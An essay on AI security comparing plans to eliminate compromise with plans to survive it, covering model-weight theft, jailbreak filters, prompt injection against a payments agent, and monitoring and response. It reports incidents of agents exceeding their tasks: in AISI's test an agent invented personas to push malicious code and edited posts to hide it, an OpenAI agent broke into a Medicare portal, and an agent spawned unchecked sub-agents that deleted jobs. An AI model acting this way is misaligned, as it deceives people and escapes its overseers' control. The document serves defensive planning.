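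Once the thief has a full copy of the model, the company can close the route the thief used and warn the authorities, but it can't switch the copy off, update its safeguards or see what anyone does with it. The damage still has some limits, because the thief needs computers to run the model and newer models will overtake it. A spy agency would probably keep its copy secret, whereas a criminal who posts the file online makes it available to everyone.

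Unauthorised access to a model that stays on the company's own servers is much easier to end. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. Because they never had the weights, they could no longer use the model after that, though they kept any answers they had already received.

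### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the RAND report its chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. RAND sets out five security levels rather than a single defence that stops every attack by anyone. It defines each level by the attackers it should withstand, and describes those attackers by the resources they can spend on a single operation.

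| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
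| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels therefore measure the resources an attacker needs, and none of them makes theft impossible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns the fifth and highest level into detailed requirements, says only that such security "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority state operation. Its references include US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for enclosures that block radio signals.

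A company could come closer to eliminating compromise by keeping the weights on a computer with no outside connection, but then it couldn't sell access to the model. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online. It sees more promise in interfaces that let software use the weights but not copy them, since few jobs require reading the whole file. Such an interface is another reference monitor, and its security depends on how few exceptions the company allows.

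### Which thieves developers plan for

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic committed to protecting the weights of its more dangerous models against most attackers outside governments, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The commitment excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", which the report defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

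This is roughly RAND's third level without the best-placed insiders. The definition may exclude more people than it seems to. The post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, on the forum LessWrong, interprets Anthropic's position as also excluding executives at the firms that supply its computers.

The exclusions hadn't changed by August. rud.is reports that, according to Anthropic, no leading developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop the excluded attackers. The company expects stopping them to get harder, because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers gain from better AI faster than defenders do. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as developers close the other ways of getting at a model's abilities.

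Most of the ten controls that Anthropic lists slow a thief down or make the theft easier to spot. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and makes people with special privileges log in again every hour. One control aims to make stolen credentials useless outside approved networks. These measures are sensible, but they don't eliminate the risk of theft, as the test requires when the harm can't be reversed. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop the attackers most able to steal the weights. Saying so openly is better than promising protection that doesn't exist. But anyone who thinks such a theft would be intolerable has to object to the weights existing at all, since no present defence meets the test's standard.

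### Answers that teach someone to do harm

In the payroll example, ordinary software sits between the model's decision and the harm. Such software has much less room to intervene when someone asks a model how to make a virus more dangerous, because the answer itself is what the person wants. A filter can check the answer before the user sees it, but after that the developer can close the account and still can't remove what the user has learnt.

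A developer that discovers misuse can still withhold the help its model has not yet given. According to rud.is, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. If so, a developer that notices on the third day has given away only part of what the user needed. The user also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so other people may have a chance to intervene.

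The same failure that disables a filter can also disable the records needed to notice misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people who rated Anthropic's models for outside suppliers used them without the filters that block dangerous biology, in about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. If it had found misuse eleven months late, it could have reported the person but could not have taken back the answers.

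Developers accept that the filters won't catch everything. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent every "universal jailbreak", a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to make any that remain "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers had found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief test.

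Detecting jailbreaks "before they are used at scale" protects against some harms better than others. A criminal who wants to break into thousands of companies needs a jailbreak that keeps working, so early detection prevents most of the damage. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs to succeed only once, so detection may come too late unless Anthropic is right that the work takes weeks.

### Private data

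After a leak, a firm can change its passwords and pay people who lose money to fraud. It may also be able to stop a thief who has taken one department's files from taking another's. But an employee's medical history can't be replaced the way a password can, and paying her doesn't restore her privacy once a colleague has read about her illness.

The surest way to limit such a loss is to hold less data, since nobody can steal a record that the firm has deleted. But firms also need records to detect misuse, which can do irreversible harm too. Anthropic now keeps all traffic with its strongest class of models for 30 days, because some attacks are spread over many requests that look harmless one by one. It logs every time a person views the data and deletes nearly all of it after 30 days. Even so, customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing must now trust it with a month of their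 conversations, which a breach could permanently expose.

### Damage to machines and people

Damage inside a computer is often the easiest to undo. In an incident at Anthropic that rud.is describes, old instructions led an agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring those agents and learnt of them only through the deletion. Firms can usually rerun deleted jobs, and they can budget for the lost time and money.

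Backups and repeatable work turn a permanent loss into a delay, as long as the agent can't reach the backups. Damage to physical equipment is harder to reverse. An engineer can close a circuit breaker that an attacker has opened, but replacing a large transformer that the attacker has burned out may take months. Compensation can pay for the transformer, but it can't undo the death of a patient while the hospital has no power.

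Here, designers can contain harm in a way that the other cases don't allow. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the control software commands, so an email that deceives a model connected to that software cannot keep the valve shut. Wherever engineers can add such a limit, they can come close to eliminating the worst outcome even if the software and any connected model can still be compromised.

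### Leaving the capability out

Once model weights or dangerous knowledge get out, they can't be taken back, so some people would rather remove what makes their loss dangerous. If a model can't help with a cyberattack, it matters less who steals or tricks it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a partial version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Publishing weights has much the same effect as a leak, so any protection has to be in the model before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once the files have spread, the developer has little ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

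According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code chosen by the attacker, with the usual protections switched on.

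A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would make little difference to an attacker. If the tasks were independent, an attacker with two flaws to try would have a 96% chance of exploiting at least one, compared with 99% without the removal. As Maier points out, the released version is also much better at exploiting flaws than the previous model, Kimi K3, so attackers gain from the upgrade despite the removal.

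Most of the remaining ability probably comes from general skill at programming, because someone who understands how a program works also understands how it breaks. If so, a developer can't remove the ability to hack without giving up much of the programming skill that customers want. People who download the weights can also train them further on the security material that was left out.

Moonshot defends the release by saying it adds little to what attackers already have. It says it doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But developers of closed models can block hacking tasks for some users. Anthropic says its filters keep Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. If the closed models in Moonshot's comparison have similar filters, K3.1 Pro gives attackers something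 they couldn't easily get before.

Developers can also choose not to release a model they have built. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal the weights from the server where they are stored, and another company could still release something similar.

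Declining a particular use has neither problem. David C's advice that some systems may not suit a language model concerns a single deployment, and the owner can follow it without anyone else's cooperation. If a firm never gives its assistant access to the payroll, no planted email can make the assistant leak it. The firm loses some convenience, but no one else is affected. This is the easiest way for most organisations to eliminate a risk, and it requires no advance in AI.

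### One model with two sets of permissions

Restricting access is a middle option between releasing a capability to everyone and releasing it to nobody. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers divert risky requests to an older model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos and, at launch, offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

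This arrangement is reversible, unlike a release of weights. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models in June 2026, the company could do so. No government can withdraw K3.1 Pro in the same way once people have downloaded its weights.

Fable 5's safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic said at launch that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average understated the effect on biologists, because the company had deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that good and bad purposes often look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

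Suppose users ask ten million questions about biology, and ten come from people planning an attack. Blocking every question would stop all ten but also turn away 9,999,990 legitimate ones. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would let one dangerous question through but turn away only about 100,000 legitimate ones. Hardly anyone would choose the total block if the harm were a stolen password. Anthropic chose something close to it because it thought misuse of biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

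In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still don't, so Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cyber classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did.

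Access programmes for vetted researchers reduce this drawback, but someone has to vet the researchers, and attackers have reason to steal approved users' accounts. A more serious weakness is that the safeguards that make Fable different from Mythos are outside the weights, so anyone who steals Fable's weights has Mythos. Restricted access is therefore only as good as the protection against theft, which does not cover the most capable thieves.

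Rivals may also copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is known as distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic rewrites some of the text that Fable shows between steps to make distillation less useful. In Anthropic's tests, the rewriting clearly helped for coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust", as quoted by rud.is.

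### Whether society can absorb a release

If restrictions only delay the spread of a capability, people need a way to live with it afterwards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, gives three reasons not to rely on controlling the models. Training gets cheaper, so smaller and smaller groups can build a dangerous model. The controls sometimes fail. They also block good uses along with bad ones, as Fable's biologists found.

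Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance discourages people who have a capability from using it dangerously. Defence blocks or reduces the first harm when someone tries to misuse it. Remedy limits the damage that follows. Suppose a model has taught someone how to build a virus. Criminal penalties might deter that person from trying. If the person tried anyway, a company that makes DNA to order might screen their request and refuse it. If the virus still got out, vaccines and treatments would reduce deaths.

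In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing use from a fraudulent one, but a mail provider can see that the same message went to a million people. They also think that attempts to restrict AI to a few companies are hard to enforce and make society more fragile, because everyone then depends on those companies' safeguards, which may fail.

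This reply is strongest for hacking. Nobody can withdraw a published model that finds flaws, but each flaw it finds is harmless wherever people have fixed it. Restricting access can give defenders time to make those fixes. For Mythos, the restriction will have achieved much of its purpose if the defenders who get the model first fix the serious flaws before an equally capable model is available to everyone.

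Defenders may have little time to prepare before open models match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It also warns that their growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A browser maker can find and fix many flaws in four months, but a hospital may take years to replace a scanner whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates.

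Biology is harder because the defences are slower and can't be installed remotely. Screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, since a buyer can go to one that doesn't. Developing, testing and producing a vaccine usually takes much longer than an epidemic needs to spread, and deaths in the meantime can't be undone. Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to happen by itself but say that adapting enough will take deliberate effort and "considerable investment". Until governments have made that investment, society's ability in principle to absorb a dangerous release is a poor reason to permit one.

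Adaptation also spreads the losses unevenly. A country can survive a wave of data theft or a blackout, and its economy may recover within a year, but a person whose medical records are online can't make them private again. She probably had no say in the model's release, and a developer who calls such a loss survivable is making that judgment for her.

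## What each goal asks of organisations

The firm with the payroll assistant has to decide which losses it can bear whenever it gives the assistant new powers. Suppose it now wants the assistant to pay suppliers as well as handle mail. The assistant would read each invoice, match it with an order and tell the bank to pay. The firm gets about 40 invoices a day, averaging $1,500, so about $60,000 a day would pass through the assistant.

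Planning for elimination requires the firm to name an event that it will make impossible. It chooses payments to bank accounts that no employee has approved, because no developer can yet promise that a model can't be manipulated. If the firm plans for survivability instead, it starts from the largest loss it could bear and works backwards.

### One agent, two plans

| | Plan for elimination | Plan for survivability |
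|---|---|---|
| Release | When reviewers can find no route by which the agent could pay an unapproved account | When the firm has calculated the most it could lose and its owners accept the figure |
| Permissions | The agent has no bank credentials and can only request payments to accounts on a list it can't edit | The agent can pay new suppliers, within spending caps, using credentials that soon expire |
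| Spending | Mostly before release, on engineering | Mostly after release, on monitoring and response |
| Measure of success | No payment to an unapproved account, and no known route to one | Money lost per incident, and hours from the first bad payment to the cut-off |
| Staff | Engineers who can redesign the payment software | Someone on call who may switch the agent off, and clerks who can pay invoices by hand |
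| Rehearsals | Hired attackers try to break the rule before release and after every change | Staff practise cutting the agent off, restoring records and working without it |

The elimination plan's rule about payments is valuable because money sent to a criminal is often gone for good. A misleading invoice might still get the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice, but the supplier can send the money back. A clerk still has to approve new accounts, after phoning the supplier on the number in the signed contract, since the number in the email may be the criminal's.

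Mail is harder because staff write to new people every day, so the firm can't list everyone the agent may contact. If the firm insists on eliminating compromise there too, the agent can only write drafts for an employee to send. The release criterion of "no known route" depends on how hard the reviewers looked, and they have to look again whenever the agent gets a new tool. A quarter without a bad payment proves little, since a firm with no defences would have the same record if nobody had attacked it.

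Under the survivability plan, the agent can pay a new supplier without waiting for the clerk. If *c* is the most it can pay in an hour, and *T* is the number of hours between the first fraudulent payment and the moment someone cuts the agent off, then

loss ≤ *c* × *T*.

If the firm caps payments at $10,000 an hour, it loses at most $30,000 when a clerk notices the fraud within three hours. If the fraud starts at six in the evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning, it could lose $150,000. The firm doesn't need to pay suppliers at night, so it can block payments outside office hours with almost no disruption.

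The plans also differ in when the firm pays. Suppose elimination costs $200,000 to build and $40,000 a year to maintain, while survivability costs $30,000 to set up and $100,000 a year, mostly for staff. Elimination is more expensive in total until nearly three years have passed. A firm that replaces its agent every two years, and has to repeat most of the engineering each time, never reaches the point where elimination is cheaper.

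The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar agent. In its example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.

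A list of approved accounts would stop those payments, as long as the agent couldn't edit the list. Caps would limit the payments, but *T* would be longer because the logs would look normal. The agencies' own advice is stricter than either plan, because it limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The firm could come closer to that by having the agent prepare each day's payments for a clerk to release.

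### Making the agent easy to stop

The survivability plan works only if someone can cut the agent off. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, so that a thief can't use them for long. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, would also keep long-lived passwords away from the model, so that a planted email can't get it to reveal them. A separate program would hold the passwords and supply a short-lived credential only after checking the requested action.

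The firm can also replace permanent actions with reversible ones. The agent can archive messages instead of deleting them. It can also schedule payments for the next day, which gives the clerk time to cancel them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval for those that could do the most damage. Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself can be persuaded not to ask.

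Backups and logs need protection from the agent too. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider tells a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent couldn't write to the logs, the cleanup would fail and the firm would still have a record of the request.

A manual fallback makes it easier to decide to switch the agent off. If a clerk needs six minutes per invoice, paying 40 by hand takes four hours, which is tedious but possible. Two years after the agent takes over, that clerk may have left and nobody else may know how to use the bank's website. Switching off the agent would then stop all payments, so a manager who receives an ambiguous alarm would be tempted to wait. The firm can avoid this by paying its invoices by hand for one day each quarter.

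### Whether detection and response can work in time

Even with a cap, the loss depends on *T*, and attackers have been getting faster. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a human attacker set the goals and AI agents did most of the work. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that the attack took under ten hours and estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks.

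The agents got in through a public interface and mapped the internal network. They searched the company's code for passwords and access tokens, then used these to take administrator credentials from the system that stored the company's secrets. They also used the company's AI service to continue the attack. None of this required a previously unknown flaw or unusual skill. On the attacker's orders, an agent left behind an 80-page report on the company's weaknesses.

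This is a single case from a company that sells help with such attacks, and the two weeks are an estimate. Earlier in 2026, Unit 42's director of threat intelligence thought AI-assisted attacks didn't yet require organisations to redesign their defences. But defenders were short of time before agents became common. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* reports that the average time from break-in to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, and that in one case in five the theft came less than an hour after the break-in. The 2026 attack suggests that AI can bring this speed to a long, complicated intrusion.

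Ten hours is enough for a team that notices an intruder in the second hour and can act in the third, but not for one that reads its logs each morning. In *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, Lorica (2026) suggests that organisations measure the time from detection to containment. He points out that a firm can understand an attack perfectly and still fail to stop it in time if revoking credentials takes three approvals and a meeting. He recommends deciding in advance which responses should be automatic and which the security team can take without asking for approval.

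In the ransomware case, the agents had set up several overlapping ways to get back in, including login keys, cloud accounts and programs that restarted themselves, so revoking a single credential wouldn't have been enough. Unit 42 therefore advises defenders to use automated procedures to revoke credentials, end open sessions, freeze software releases and isolate cloud accounts all at once.

Automatic responses often interrupt legitimate work, because most alarms are false. Suppose the firm's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. At ten minutes each, checking those 20 alarms takes over three hours a day. If there is one real attack every 60 working days, staff will check about 1,200 false alarms for each real one. At that rate, the firm could tolerate a half-hour pause on one payment after each alarm, but not an automatic shutdown of the whole firm. Like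 the agent's actions, responses are safer to automate if they are easy to undo.

Monitoring that checks each request separately can also miss an attack spread over several messages. Controlled Agency reports that this happened in its own test, but it gives no method or data. One email might ask the payments agent to update a supplier's contact name, the next might give a new phone number, and a week later a third might give a new bank account. A clerk who calls the updated number to check would reach the criminal. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the payment with the supplier's whole history.

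A fixed rule can stop a harm that takes a single step, such as emailing the payroll, when even a fast team can't. In the ransomware case, the attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the files that set up the company's cloud systems, but a rule protecting those files from unauthorised changes blocked the attempt without anyone having to notice it.

Response also requires people who know their roles. In *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, Kramarz (2026) recommends that organisations rehearse a plan that names who decides what and provides another way to communicate if the usual channels are under attack. The firm especially needs another way to communicate because its agent reads the mail, so an intruder who controls the agent can read any emails about how to shut them out. Kramarz also expects future attacking agents to be quieter than today's, which would make detection slower even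 if response became faster.

### The AI Security Institute's test

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how organisations with plenty of expertise coped when agents went beyond their tasks. Both raised the same problems of authority, detection and disclosure as prompt injection, although neither involved one.

In July, the UK's AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

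In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files to real people, one of whom suspected malicious code and opened the file in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

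The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and didn't break out of their sandbox. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Bhushan calls the incident an "authority failure", in which an agent uses access it already has for something nobody meant to allow. He contrasts it with a "containment failure" such as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents defeated the controls around them.

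The distinction is useful because a stronger sandbox wouldn't have stopped AISI's agents. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because downloading tools doesn't require permission to create accounts or post messages, and least privilege would have denied both permissions. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Detection also depended partly on luck, since an agent that hadn't used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

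A quick response therefore does much less to limit the damage when detection is slow. The payments agent is capped at $10,000 an hour, so an hour's delay would cost the firm at most $10,000, but three eight-hour days before anyone noticed could cost $240,000. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident began in June, when OpenAI was running an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then broke into a portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

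The agent made the server run commands sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information. As in AISI's test, the agent had much more access than its task needed. It needed to read public pages to research spending, and a filter on outgoing requests might have stopped it from sending commands to the server. Services Australia could also have prevented the breach by removing the flaw in its portal, as secure-by-design advice recommends.

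It took a long time for the warning to reach anyone who could act on it:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
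| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learnt of the incident | 92 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and it then took another 29 days to send the warning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. That may be a sensible way to write a report, but a victim should be warned sooner. Services Australia needed to know only which page was vulnerable, and anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it until it was fixed.

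Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer then told a parliamentary inquiry about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

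There were also delays on the Australian side, where nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An organisation that rehearses only for breaches it discovers itself may respond slowly when a stranger reports one. The firm should publish a contact that someone monitors all day, and keep a list of whom to call at its bank and main suppliers.

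By contrast, AISI notified GitHub, where its agents had acted, before publishing its report. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It has also contacted other affected parties. Everyone the agents had targeted was outside AISI, as Services Australia was outside OpenAI, so a survivability plan that covers only the organisation's own systems leaves out the people who most need to be notified.

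### What current rules require

Few of the rules and standards for AI security require elimination, and most of those that bear on the firm's agent are voluntary. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which any organisation can adopt, groups security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The last three assume that some attacks get past the protection. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, began to adapt the framework to AI. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, the institute is still reviewing comments on that draft. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaces "AI" throughout the page.)

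ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems as TS 104 223. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also sets security requirements, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring. An agent that handles ordinary mail and invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

| Text | Force | What it asks for | Goal |
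|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Voluntary | Manage and reduce risk across all six functions | Mostly survivability |
| NIST's AI profile | Voluntary, still a draft | The same functions, applied to securing AI systems, defending with AI and resisting attacks that use AI | Mostly survivability |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Design systems to withstand attacks, limit their permissions, and test plans for incidents and recovery | Both |
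| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Advice | Keep agents to low-risk tasks, limit their access, and be able to reverse their actions | Survivability, with elimination by leaving some uses out |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law, for high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life | Both |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners state their priorities most clearly. Until standards mature, they want organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also recommend filters for prompt injection and training against attacks, but treat both as layers of defence that may fail.

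Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both goals. High-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, which could mean that attacks fail or that the systems recover from them. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act requires security appropriate to the risks, so a provider doesn't break the law merely because an attack succeeds.

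David C's advice to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection follows the ETSI standard. The standard calls for attack-resistant design and a tested recovery plan, so it does not favour one goal over the other. The firm could include both measures in either of its plans.

None of the five texts sets a maximum loss or a maximum time to detect a compromise, so the firm has to choose those limits itself. Without them, it could satisfy most of the texts' requirements by writing a response plan and testing it once a year, even though its agent could still empty the bank account overnight.

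Voluntary guidance can still affect how an organisation is judged after a breach. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators and others may use NIST's AI profile as a benchmark for whether an organisation took reasonable care. If they do, a firm that ignored the profile might have to explain that decision in court.

### Who bears the loss

Accepting that some breaches will happen is easier for an organisation that doesn't bear all the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a payroll leak would do $1,000,000 of harm, of which the firm would bear $300,000 and its employees the rest. For $50,000 a year, the firm could cut the annual chance of a leak from 15% to 5%. This would reduce the expected harm by $100,000 a year, so the measure is worth buying. But the firm's own expected loss would drop by only $30,000 a year, so if it counts only its own losses, it would refuse and call the risk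 survivable.

An organisation has little financial reason to include losses to outsiders in its plan unless the law or a contract makes it pay for them. Services Australia, for example, hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, but its staff had to investigate and repair the portal.

Demanding zero breaches creates different problems. If a manager's bonus depends on reporting none, the manager has reason not to look for them, to call a breach a "vulnerability", or to delay reporting it until after further investigation. The manager may also buy controls that look strict but achieve little, such as a filter advertised as stopping prompt injection, or a confirmation box that employees click through 40 times a day.

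Organisations often report late even where the law requires them to report. An Australian audit, described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, found that Services Australia sent the privacy regulator 165 data breach notifications between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It sent 117 of them, or 71%, at least 50 days after learning of the breach. By that measure, the agency was usually slower than OpenAI had been with the Medicare warning. The figures don't show whether fear of blame caused the delays, but they do suggest that a legal duty alone doesn't produce prompt disclosure.

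An organisation can reduce these problems by setting different targets for software and people. A sensible target for a payment program is zero payments to unapproved accounts. Employees need targets they can meet by being honest, such as reporting a suspected breach within an hour. The organisation can then respond to a reported failure by repairing the program, and penalise only people who hide failures.

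Liability can shift some of the loss back to whoever could have prevented it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false advice from its website chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but the ruling suggests that a firm will find it hard to blame its agent when a customer loses money.

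Software makers may also have to pay for harm caused by defects in their products. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a maker can't reduce its liability to an injured person by pointing out that a hacker exploited the defect. This gives makers more reason to remove flaws. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and the destruction of personal data files, not a business's losses to a fraudster or the leak of an employee's salary. In those cases, the firm using the agent would have to rely on its contract with the developer, and software contracts often cap what the developer owes.

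Insurance could cover some of the rest. It can encourage better security if insurers charge less to firms that use spending caps or practise responding to a compromise, but it weakens the incentive to take care if every firm pays the same price. Insurers have also begun to withdraw from AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

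Insurers have good reason to be cautious, since one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. But for a firm that accepts breaches, an exclusion can make an otherwise bearable loss unbearable. Even a policy without an exclusion may pay much less when a criminal tricks an authorised person into sending money than when an intruder takes it from the firm's account. A loss caused by a misled agent using the firm's own credentials could be treated as either. A firm counting on insurance to survive a $150,000 loss overnight should ask its insurer which treatment would apply, and get the answer in writing before it lets the agent pay anyone.
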